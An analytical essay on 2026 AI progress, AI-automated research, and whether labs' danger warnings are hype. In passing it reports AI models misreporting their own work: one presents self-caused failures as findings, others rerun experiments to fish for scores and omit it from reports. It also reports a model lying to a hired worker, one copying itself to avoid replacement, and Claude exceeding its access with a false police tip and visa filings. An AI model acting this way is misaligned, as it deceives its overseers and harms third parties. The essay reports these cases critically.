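Todd chose which forecasts to score, and a different selection looks less dramatic. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7. The forecasters were also about right on a test of AI research skills, but 20 points too low on a hacking test. So people who follow the field closely could predict a year ahead reasonably well. The large errors came from longer forecasts and from questions about discovery.

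### High scores and failed tasks

Much of the work in a job is harder to grade than the tasks that tests favor, so Epoch AI tried models on its own work. Its staff gave them tasks they do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

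That does not mean the models are 65 percent of the way to replacing anyone, since the missing items may be the hard ones. Epoch's staff would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. However, Epoch had already dropped a basic charting task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

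In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong reported that none of the six models she graded in November met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt.

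AI performance on freelance work shows the same combination of fast progress and frequent failure. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compared AI output with a paid professional's work on projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. When the test came out, the best agent's work was good enough on 2.5 percent of projects. Fable 5 later reached 15.8 percent, about six times the earlier rate, but still failed on about five projects in six.

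Unreliability protects people from some dangers more than others. A criminal can run a flawed agent a hundred times and use the one attempt that works. A model trying to escape human control might have to get many things right in a row while people were watching, and a blunder like Astra's could expose it.

### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's argument does not depend on models being bad at anything. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word allows for enormous effects. They object to treating AI as a separate species that acts for itself. They distinguish capability, which is what a system can do under test, from power, which is the ability to change the world, and they argue that people can control power without limiting capability.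 For example, a model could argue better than any lawyer and still have no influence on a court that does not let it file documents.

They also expect the effects to come slowly. Researchers first have to invent a method, then companies have to build products on it, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings around them. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. The slow pace leaves time for ordinary safeguards such as audits, restricted permissions and ways of shutting a system down.

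The economic record supports the skeptics so far. Apollo's chief economist found that profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were flat at 493 large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms (Linford, *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage*, 2026). In software, where agents are strongest, human reviewers have become the bottleneck. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an Ars Technica report on research that found coding agents produced more code but no more finished software. Lee Vinsel, who coined the word "criti-hype", told a meeting of historians in November that people are taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026).

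Sales are the main evidence that language models are capable. Revenue of $100 billion a year by July is very fast adoption compared with that of electricity, but customers can spend a lot on a tool before getting much out of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor made one prediction about capability, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. It still holds, but only just. In Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a draw. The margin was 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who suspected in 2025 that language models were poorly suited to forecasting, withdrew that view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

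The claim that institutions will keep control is the hardest part of the argument to test, because it depends on what they choose to do. In October 2026 Anthropic published an account of unintended actions Claude had taken during tests and in internal use. Claude had given the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide and submitted visa applications through a State Department website. Anthropic responded by cutting its internal tests off from the live internet. A critic of the existential account can point out that the company found the problem and removed the access. But Claude had that access because its developers found it convenient, and no outside institution had to approve it. The existential account also assumes that a capable agent would seek power for itself, which slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not rule out.

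### AI that does AI research

Slow adoption of AI is least likely to delay the AI companies, whose staff build and understand the tools and can use a new model the day it is ready. If AI could take over the research that produces better AI, capability might rise very quickly while most of the economy carried on as before. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for when this process needs no human intervention. It describes current practice as partial automation, in which agents write code and run experiments while people set priorities and judge the results.

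Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and its meaning depends heavily on how "led" is defined. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic was already attributing only a single-digit percentage of "directional decisions" to humans in June. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless they measure quite different things.

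METR's researchers spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment. They estimated that the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

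The estimate is less certain than it sounds. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. It also rests mostly on tasks with clear answers, which models do best. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

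Epoch AI tested whether models could do research by themselves (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The group gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each on specialised chips and asked them to invent a new post-training technique. It compared their work with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that method or had internet access.

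GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training, and adjusting for that lowered the figure to 15 percent. Most of the gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's final report barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's left them out. Two newer models that had probably seen the human method in training did better than Sol and Fable 5 but still fell short of the human method.

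Other attempts at full automation have had similar results. Agents in Princeton's CRUX project did the engineering for two research questions, but the original authors, acting as judges, rejected both papers (MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement*, 2026, gives the background). *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports that an AI-written paper passed the first round of review at a machine learning workshop. This was a first, though the workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions. The AI company Prime Intellect found that none of its agents' research runs produced a fundamentally new method.

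METR's finding and Epoch's can both be right. Suppose AI does a fraction *f* of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and does it *k* times faster, while people do the rest at their old speed. The project then goes 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*) times faster. Even if AI does half of the work instantly, research goes only twice as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over at least 90 percent of the work. So models that write code and run experiments well, but have few good ideas, could produce roughly the acceleration METR measured without being close to running a laboratory. The formula leaves out computing power, which may limit the speed-up sooner.

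What happens next depends on how quickly the human share shrinks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and will have nearly automated it by the end of that year. That is a large extrapolation from a short series of self-ratings, particularly if models took the easy parts first. But progress in mathematics has already disproved the assumption that the hard parts would take decades.

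METR and Anthropic agree that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). That same month, OpenAI judged that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" threshold for self-improvement (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

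### Common ground with *AI 2027*

Narayanan and Kapoor have clarified their position more than retreated from it. In September 2025, after GPT-5 disappointed many users, they warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that people who had adopted their view for that reason might have misunderstood it, because their thesis never required models to stop improving. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but denies that any milestone inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

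This condition protects the argument from the mathematical results, but makes it depend on the question METR and Epoch were trying to answer. If AI research becomes fully automated, Narayanan and Kapoor can still argue that factories, courts and hospitals will change slowly. They would have a harder time arguing that institutions could keep up with the systems they were supposed to control.

Their main opponents have also shifted their position slightly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the things they could measure was about 65 percent as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the takeoff they had placed in 2027 would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

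In November 2025 the two sides published a joint essay in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until systems can do almost everything people can, and that such systems would not be normal if they arrived soon. They expected models to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks while still failing at mundane tasks, and this describes 2026 fairly well. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems for the foreseeable future, and that governments should watch for any attempt to automate AI research in secret. Much of the evidence a government would need to detect such an attempt is the kind Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

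## Why would a company advertise its product as dangerous?

Outsiders cannot see a company's internal evidence, so they have to judge its warnings partly by what it gains from giving them. According to the hype account, it gains a great deal, because a product that could end civilisation must be very powerful. Critics who hold this view claim both that the warnings benefit companies and that companies give them for that reason. Most of the evidence concerns the first claim, and there is less of it than the critics' confidence suggests.

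### From criti-hype to doom trolling

Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay about critics rather than companies. In the essay, which Belshaw quotes at length in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Vinsel complained about writers who keep a vendor's picture of extraordinary change but replace the benefits with risks, as if they "take press releases from startups and cover them with hellscapes." Among them he included academics who had won large grants since the 1990s to study one "emerging technology" after another. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he added in 2024 that such researchers often prefer technologies hardly anyone uses yet to those already doing harm.

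In Vinsel's original version, the company makes the promises and the critic raises the fears, but from 2023 AI executives did both. Vinsel discussed AI doom in these terms on a Vice podcast, and other writers left critics out of their accounts. In April 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) called fear "the ultimate sales pitch" in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*. She thought executives had by then moved on from warning of extinction to warning of mass unemployment, though extinction was back in the headlines by September.

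Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls the practice "doom trolling". He argues that if the companies believe their products might destroy the species, they should stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't believe it, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. The argument has some moral force, but it is a poor guide to what executives believe, because people often carry on with things they think are harmful, especially if they expect a rival to do them anyway. One of Newport's readers pointed out that fossil fuel companies in the 1970s knew about the risks of their business and kept going. But those companies hid what they knew, so the comparison doesn't explain why AI companies publicise the risks.

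Michael Serazio's October 2026 essay avoids the dilemma. Serazio writes that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising" because the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history. But an advertisement works only if somebody responds to it, and different audiences might draw very different conclusions from a warning.

### Buyers

The buyer in Serazio's example of the office email infers usefulness from danger, so the company gains a sale without having to demonstrate anything.

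Danger doesn't sell most products. Newport imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames. Nobody would take that as a sign of a better truck, because a fire is a defect that hurts the owner. To cause human extinction, however, a machine would have to be extremely good at planning. Extinction would also strike everyone, whether or not they had bought a subscription, so the risk gives no single customer a reason not to buy. If companies choose their warnings to increase sales, they should be eager to discuss dangers that everyone shares and reluctant to discuss faults that would hurt a particular customer. Anthropic fits this prediction badly, since it also publishes embarrassing faults, such as the false tip that Claude gave the Philadelphia police.

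Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people infer power from danger. In survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, extinction headlines slightly raised readers' ratings of how capable AI was of causing existential harm. But readers were rating AI's power to do harm, not its usefulness, and they made no buying decisions. A better experiment would compare how much corporate buyers would pay for the same product with and without a warning.

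AI companies use a different pitch when they pay for airtime. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The hype account therefore lacks support in the first place one would look for a company's sales pitch. Its proponents can reply, perhaps correctly, that warnings reach buyers through the news, which is free and more believable than a commercial.

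Sales figures don't help much either. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic had 11,900 business customers paying over $100,000 a year by the time it applied to sell shares, up from 950 in September 2025. Anthropic warned loudly throughout that period, but its models also improved a great deal. It charges over 2.5 times OpenAI's price for the use of its best model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch*. Customers may pay that price because of a reputation for dangerous power, or simply because they find that the model does their work better.

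### Investors

Investors are supposed to infer that a technology powerful enough to end the world has an almost unlimited market. The company gains very large sums of capital. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public, gave the public its first full look at these sums on 26 October 2026. The table combines Tully's figures from that filing with those in an update of 2 November, which Fortune covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, and with the share sale that Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November.

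| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, first half of 2025 | $1.16 billion |
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $567 million |
| Cash and short-term investments before the share sale | $122 billion |
| Seven computing contracts | $630 billion, of which 70% is non-cancellable |
| All future spending commitments, as of the November filing | About $895 billion |
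| Anthropic's own proceeds from the share sale, before fees | About $79 billion (956 million shares at $83) |

The company also reported a loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but nearly all of that was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, and the charge grew as the company became more valuable. Without that charge and some others, such as employees' stock awards, it made a profit of $1.62 billion. The commitments are a better measure of what Anthropic needs from investors. They come to about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace, so anyone who buys the shares has to expect sales to multiply.

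In August the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors its total addressable market exceeded $30 trillion. *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate* (Nolan, 2026) defines this as the annual revenue a company would earn if it captured every possible sale. Anthropic reportedly counted all the work that AI models could do, so its estimate is roughly the wage bill for that work. The total is close to the whole output of the US economy. Uber once claimed a market of $6 trillion and SpaceX recently claimed $28.5 trillion, according to *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic's reported sales target for the end of the decade is close to $200 billion, less than 1 percent of its claimed market. The venture capitalist Alex Brunicki told Nolan that professional investors would build their own forecasts, while small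 investors were more likely to take the figure at face value.

A market estimate of this kind depends on AI doing people's jobs, not on AI escaping control, so the warning that goes with it is the one about unemployment that Olson noticed. Investors can read a forecast that AI will soon do most office work as a revenue projection, even though it threatens office workers.

The extinction argument and the investment case overlap more directly on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as making this process the core of the business plan, with the company expecting to lose to its rivals without it. Many people who worry about extinction fear this same process, so an investor who takes their fear seriously has also accepted much of the case for buying the shares.

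The evidence that investors ignore the warnings is better than the evidence that they reward companies for them. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) appeared in September, the same week Anthropic insiders aired their fears. When Axios asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the ratings company S&P, answered "No". Axios suggested that the danger might even help AI companies, since businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the attention was welcome before a share sale. These are informed opinions, but nobody in the article had measured an effect.

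An investor choosing between shares can ignore the risk of extinction if extinction would wipe out every investment. Suppose its probability is *p*. A share that would otherwise return *A* then has an expected return of (1 − *p*) × *A*, and one that would otherwise return *B* has an expected return of (1 − *p*) × *B*. Both returns shrink by the same factor, so the better share is still better. The risk might lead someone to save less and spend more now, but it gives them no reason to sell shares in Anthropic and buy shares in a company outside AI.

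Some investors do worry about the lesser consequences of danger. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Axios that some of his peers feared the White House would respond to the talk of doom by taking a stake in the company, which would dilute theirs. Mark Malek of the brokerage Siebert worried more about an ordinary failure, like the faulty software update that once wiped out much of the security company CrowdStrike's market value.

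The usual way to measure how warnings affect investors is to see how a share price moves after an unexpected one. Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading only on 19 November, eleven days before it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026), so there was no earlier public price to study. Private investors had competed fiercely for its shares in May, when it raised $65 billion (Fortune, 2026). The November price of $83 a share was above the planned range of $70 to $78 (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026) and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). In October, however, Tully had written of an anticipated $1.8 to $2 trillion. Investors may have found the warnings attractive, disregarded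 them, or bought despite them because revenue had grown fourteenfold in a year.

### Warnings that the law requires

The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus can also look like advertising. The company spent about 94 pages on risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), and told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

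But US securities law requires a company to describe the main risks of buying its shares, and investors can sue if the registration statement leaves out an important one. Lawyers therefore include almost everything. Nolan notes that Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. If the filing had omitted the subject, any shareholder who later lost money in an AI disaster could have quoted him in court. A company would have written such a passage whether it believed in the danger or only wanted to avoid lawsuits, so the passage is weak evidence of either marketing or sincerity.

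The company had more choice about emphasis. Mowshowitz, who thinks the danger is real, complained that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and that Anthropic wanted to sound "as much as possible like a normal company". Anthropic also did not open its sales pitch with extinction, which no law required it to do. In its video for prospective investors, Amodei promised "an age of miracles" if humanity got the technology right, and said that Anthropic had to manage the risks carefully while running a viable business.

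### Recruits

A researcher who thinks AI could decide humanity's future may also think no other job matters as much. A company that encourages this belief can attract people who could earn just as much at its rivals, and they may be more loyal to it.

It is plausible that Anthropic's warnings help it recruit. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company as built around the fear that AI could end humanity. Some people who worry about extinction do work there, including Joe Carlsmith, who was writing about AI motivations before he joined. But a company that sincerely feared extinction would attract the same people, so their presence is little evidence of why Anthropic gives the warnings. Nor does it show how many would have come anyway for the salary, the shares or the chance to work on the best models. It would help to know whether researchers accept lower pay at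 companies that warn more.

Recruiting this way can also hurt the company, because people who joined out of fear may leave, and say why, if they decide the company is not acting on that fear. Jacob Coxon did so two months before the share sale, and Nolan reports that Anthropic is losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. An executive who was only pretending to worry would be taking a considerable risk by hiring so many people who were sincerely worried.

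### The public

If a language model is too powerful and strange for ordinary people to judge, its makers may seem to be the only ones who can manage it. This gives them authority. Journalists quote them, politicians consult them, and they may help write the rules.

In a podcast transcribed in *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* (Hendrix, 2026), the sociologist Andreu Belsunces said that people differ greatly in their power to create hype. A chief executive has a platform and a presumption of expertise that a nurse or a union official lacks. Belsunces said that journalists, politicians and research centres also profit from hype. His colleague Jascha Bareis admitted that critics give sensational claims more attention by attacking them.

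The most detailed study of how this worked for chatbots is Bareis's *Ask Me Anything ◕‿◕* (2026), which examines the websites of six chatbots, statements by prominent technology figures, and *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. Bareis found four recurring themes: chatbots as sources of knowledge, panic over their uncanny behaviour, a battle between technology giants, and a future that would bring either apocalypse or salvation. The study is good evidence that promises and warnings appeared together and that newspapers helped to spread both. Because it interprets texts, it cannot show what readers came to believe or whether they trusted the companies more. Bareis also defines hype as exaggerated and implausible, so anyone using his definition to call a warning hype must first show that the danger is implausible.

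Politicians have listened to the companies but have not always deferred to them. Ursula von der Leyen repeated the wording of the extinction statement in 2023, and Amodei was among the AI executives who met Donald Trump at the White House in September 2026. But in February of that year, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The order suggests that officials did not believe only Anthropic could be trusted with its models.

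Anthropic has turned concern about danger into authority more successfully inside the company than outside it. It is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance profit against a stated public purpose, and its prospectus links that status to its commitment to "safety and responsibility". A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company will generally choose most of the directors, and a single share held by the founders carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Investors therefore paid $79 billion for very little control. But technology founders have often kept control of their companies without mentioning extinction, so the warnings may not have been necessary.

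### Reasons to keep quiet

Fear of AI also hurts the companies that make it. *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (The State of AI, 2026) cites a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent in a year. Gizmodo relayed a CNBC report, based on anonymous sources, that Anthropic would list public hostility to AI among the key risks in its prospectus. Job losses, data centres and bad chatbots may have done more than fear of extinction to make AI unpopular, but a company that needs the public's goodwill has little reason to give people another cause for hostility.

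Governments may also take the warnings literally. In June the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which briefly withdrew its two leading models. According to The Next Web, two investors told the *Financial Times* that this slowed revenue growth that month. The warnings may not have caused the controls, but a government that considers a model dangerous can quickly reduce its maker's income.

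The best-known claim that the companies had second thoughts has weak support. The State of AI, a blog that promotes a content company, said in a June headline that the companies' bankers wanted the fear "toned down" before the companies sold shares. The article attributes the request to investors rather than bankers, and cites Newport as reporting that they made it off the record. It names no investor or company. The mild tone of Anthropic's prospectus and video is consistent with such a request, but also with ordinary legal caution.

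The same article predicted that the companies would quietly stop using the language of fear. Three months later, with the share sale approaching, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Publicly, at least, he had not toned down his warnings. The article also shows how easily the hype account can explain any behaviour. It treats three years of warnings as marketing and their predicted disappearance as "brand cleanup". An account that fits both needs other evidence, such as an internal document in which executives discuss how a warning will affect sales.

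### The critique from the left

In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer say the argument about exaggeration is focused on the wrong thing. They accept that there is plenty of hype, which they define as a false promise about what an AI tool can do or soon will do, but they argue that AI can serve its owners' purposes without fulfilling that promise.

Blix and Glimmer give the example of the US State Department using AI to scan social media and cancel the visas of people whose speech it dislikes. Such a system will flag the wrong people. But if officials want to deport many people and frighten the rest into silence, they don't need it to be accurate, because unpredictable mistakes make everyone feel at risk. Blix and Glimmer infer these aims partly from the government's refusal to correct known errors. Critics who point out that the software doesn't work as advertised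 would miss that it can still serve these aims.

Their other main example is wages. AI that does worse work than a paralegal or a programmer can still capture much of the market if it is cheaper, as flat-pack furniture did, and the mere threat of replacement can discourage employees from asking for a raise. The same claims therefore sound like a sales pitch to investors and a threat to workers. Most versions of the hype account leave out workers as an audience. In this version, employers who buy AI gain as well as the companies that sell it.

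Blix and Glimmer offer no wage data, so their account explains how AI could lower pay but doesn't show that it has. Their claim that models' design prevents them from distinguishing truth from falsehood is also hard to reconcile with the computer-checked proofs of 2026. But their main argument doesn't depend on that claim, and it gets stronger as models improve, whereas criticism that relies on showing that AI doesn't work gets weaker each year.

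### The bubble

Other critics think the exaggeration is itself the danger, because of the money that depends on it. Scherer, in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, argues that policymakers who repeat the companies' prophecies help inflate a speculative bubble. The eight most valuable US companies, all heavily invested in AI, make up nearly 40 percent of the value of the S&P 500. The large technology companies spent $410 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and he expects them to spend $650 billion in 2026, with a growing share of it borrowed. Many data centre loans fall due within a few years, so investors could face a crash even if AI does transform the economy, but more slowly than they expected. A crash would also hurt ordinary workers through their jobs and pensions.

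Some of Scherer's supporting claims are out of date. He describes language models as machines for producing plausible text that cannot learn to correct their errors, and says that all the leading developers lose billions of dollars a year. But Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, far more than the company spent on equipment. The argument about timing still holds, because a useful technology can bankrupt people who paid too much for it too early.

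Anthropic's contracts, for example, commit it to paying about $441 billion for computing whether or not it uses the capacity, equal to six and a half years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. A June commentary in Fortune (2026) estimated that open-weight models push down the price of running AI by 30 to 50 percent a year. If a company's prices fell at that rate for three years, it would have to sell roughly three to eight times as much to earn the same revenue. Customers are also looking more closely at their bills. Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that "the value didn't arrive", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), and Sam Altman called concern about costs the fairest criticism of AI so far.

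A bubble would not make the other dangers unreal, as Scherer's title implies. Share prices can collapse while the models keep working, and the data centres would still exist for someone to buy cheaply. Fixed financial commitments may even add to the danger, because a company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars whatever happens has a strong reason to keep selling its most powerful models when its own researchers would rather wait.

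## Have vendors' claims of dangerous models held up?

Outsiders usually can't test a company's claim that a new model is too dangerous to release, because they don't have the model. But some of these claims are now old enough to compare with what happened. The four best-known cases run from 2019 to December 2026. In each, the claim that a model can do something has to be judged separately from the claim that this will harm people.

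### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text. It said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications". OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce cheap, convincing disinformation. It published a technical paper and a version 8 percent of the full size, but not the training code or the full dataset.

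EFF, a digital rights group, thought the subject deserved debate but objected to "hinting about dangers without backing them up". Anyone could try the small model, but they had to rely on OpenAI's account of the full one.

In May, OpenAI replaced its refusal with a "staged release", in which it would publish larger versions a few months apart while selected research institutions studied the full model. By August it had published a version about half the full size, along with a report. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, from the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises the findings. OpenAI's partners had confirmed that GPT-2's text could be as credible as *New York Times* articles and was very hard to detect. OpenAI had found no malicious use of the published versions, and it knew of five other groups that had built the full model themselves.

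OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, nine months after announcing it. By then, other developers had published larger models. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but admitted it could not know about every threat. A fake comment written by GPT-2 looks much like one written by a person, so some misuse could easily have gone unnoticed.

OpenAI was right about what GPT-2 could do, but the harm it feared did not visibly follow. The staged release probably did little to prevent that harm, since five other groups could have published their copies. More likely, the model wasn't good enough to save a propagandist much work. Later models were good enough to do that. For example, the French agency that filled about 70 fake news sites with articles used Claude.

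In MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, doubted that "all the fanfare" was justified. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, defended the decision as a precedent. OpenAI also called the release a "test case" for developers of future powerful models.

### GPT-4 and the hired worker

In March 2023, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4, a document describing the model's training, tests and failures. The card described how GPT-4 got a worker to solve a captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors. The worker, reached through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit, asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment.

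The historian Yuval Noah Harari retold the story on the television programme *Morning Joe* in autumn 2024, as though GPT-4 had thought of hiring someone itself. He repeated it on *The Daily Show* and in the *New York Times*. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* compares his version with transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that ran the test. The researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a person on TaskRabbit and given it an account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown. They passed its messages to the worker. When GPT-4 lost track of the task, they reminded it that it could not solve captchas but the worker could.

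The system card left out the prompts and the human help, so Harari's version was close to what OpenAI had published. But the card also reported that testers had found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources without help, so OpenAI's overall claim was much milder than the story that spread. Quanta suggests that companies publish such stories because they are good advertising, but this is a guess about motive, and the negative result in the system card counts somewhat against it. Quanta corrected its essay in April 2026 because it had first misdescribed how people guided the model.

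GPT-4 did make up the vision impairment. The test shows that a model would lie to finish a task when people had given it a false identity, but not that it would choose to recruit a stranger. The result is more relevant to misuse than to loss of control, because a scammer would supply similar instructions.

Geoffrey Hinton told a similar story in July 2025, about a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid replacement. Quanta matched the story to transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In these transcripts, people had told the chatbot to pursue its goal "at all cost" and explained how it might copy itself. Hinton said he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4.

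### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), it said the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything comparable. It offered up to $100 million in free use and promised a public report within 90 days.

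More than 99 percent of the flaws still had no fix, so describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, conceded that withholding the details made some of Anthropic's claims "difficult to verify". They instead published hashes of their unpublished findings. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and nobody can feasibly construct a different document that produces the same string. Once Anthropic publishes a finding, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the company already had that exact text in April. This prevents Anthropic from inventing a finding afterwards, but it doesn't show how many of the findings that remain unpublished are worthless.

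Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, once worked on safety engineering at OpenAI. According to the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she objected that Anthropic had not compared Mythos with existing security tools and had given no false-positive rates. A false positive is a reported flaw that isn't real. If 900 of a tool's 1,000 reports are wrong, someone has to investigate all 1,000 to find the 100 real flaws. Khlaaf also thought Anthropic was presenting the restriction as a public service when the restriction kept experts from checking the claims. Henry Ajder, an AI adviser quoted in the same piece, did not consider it "security theatre" and thought the claims looked substantial.

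In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted an early reaction that the announcement "smells overhyped", again because outsiders could not evaluate the model. He added that AI can cause harm without being generally intelligent.

Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. His own company, OpenAI, has also restricted access to models because of hacking risks. In May, it limited GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards, to vetted defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). In September, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for hacking and only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities at first, Axios' *OpenAI gets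 cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

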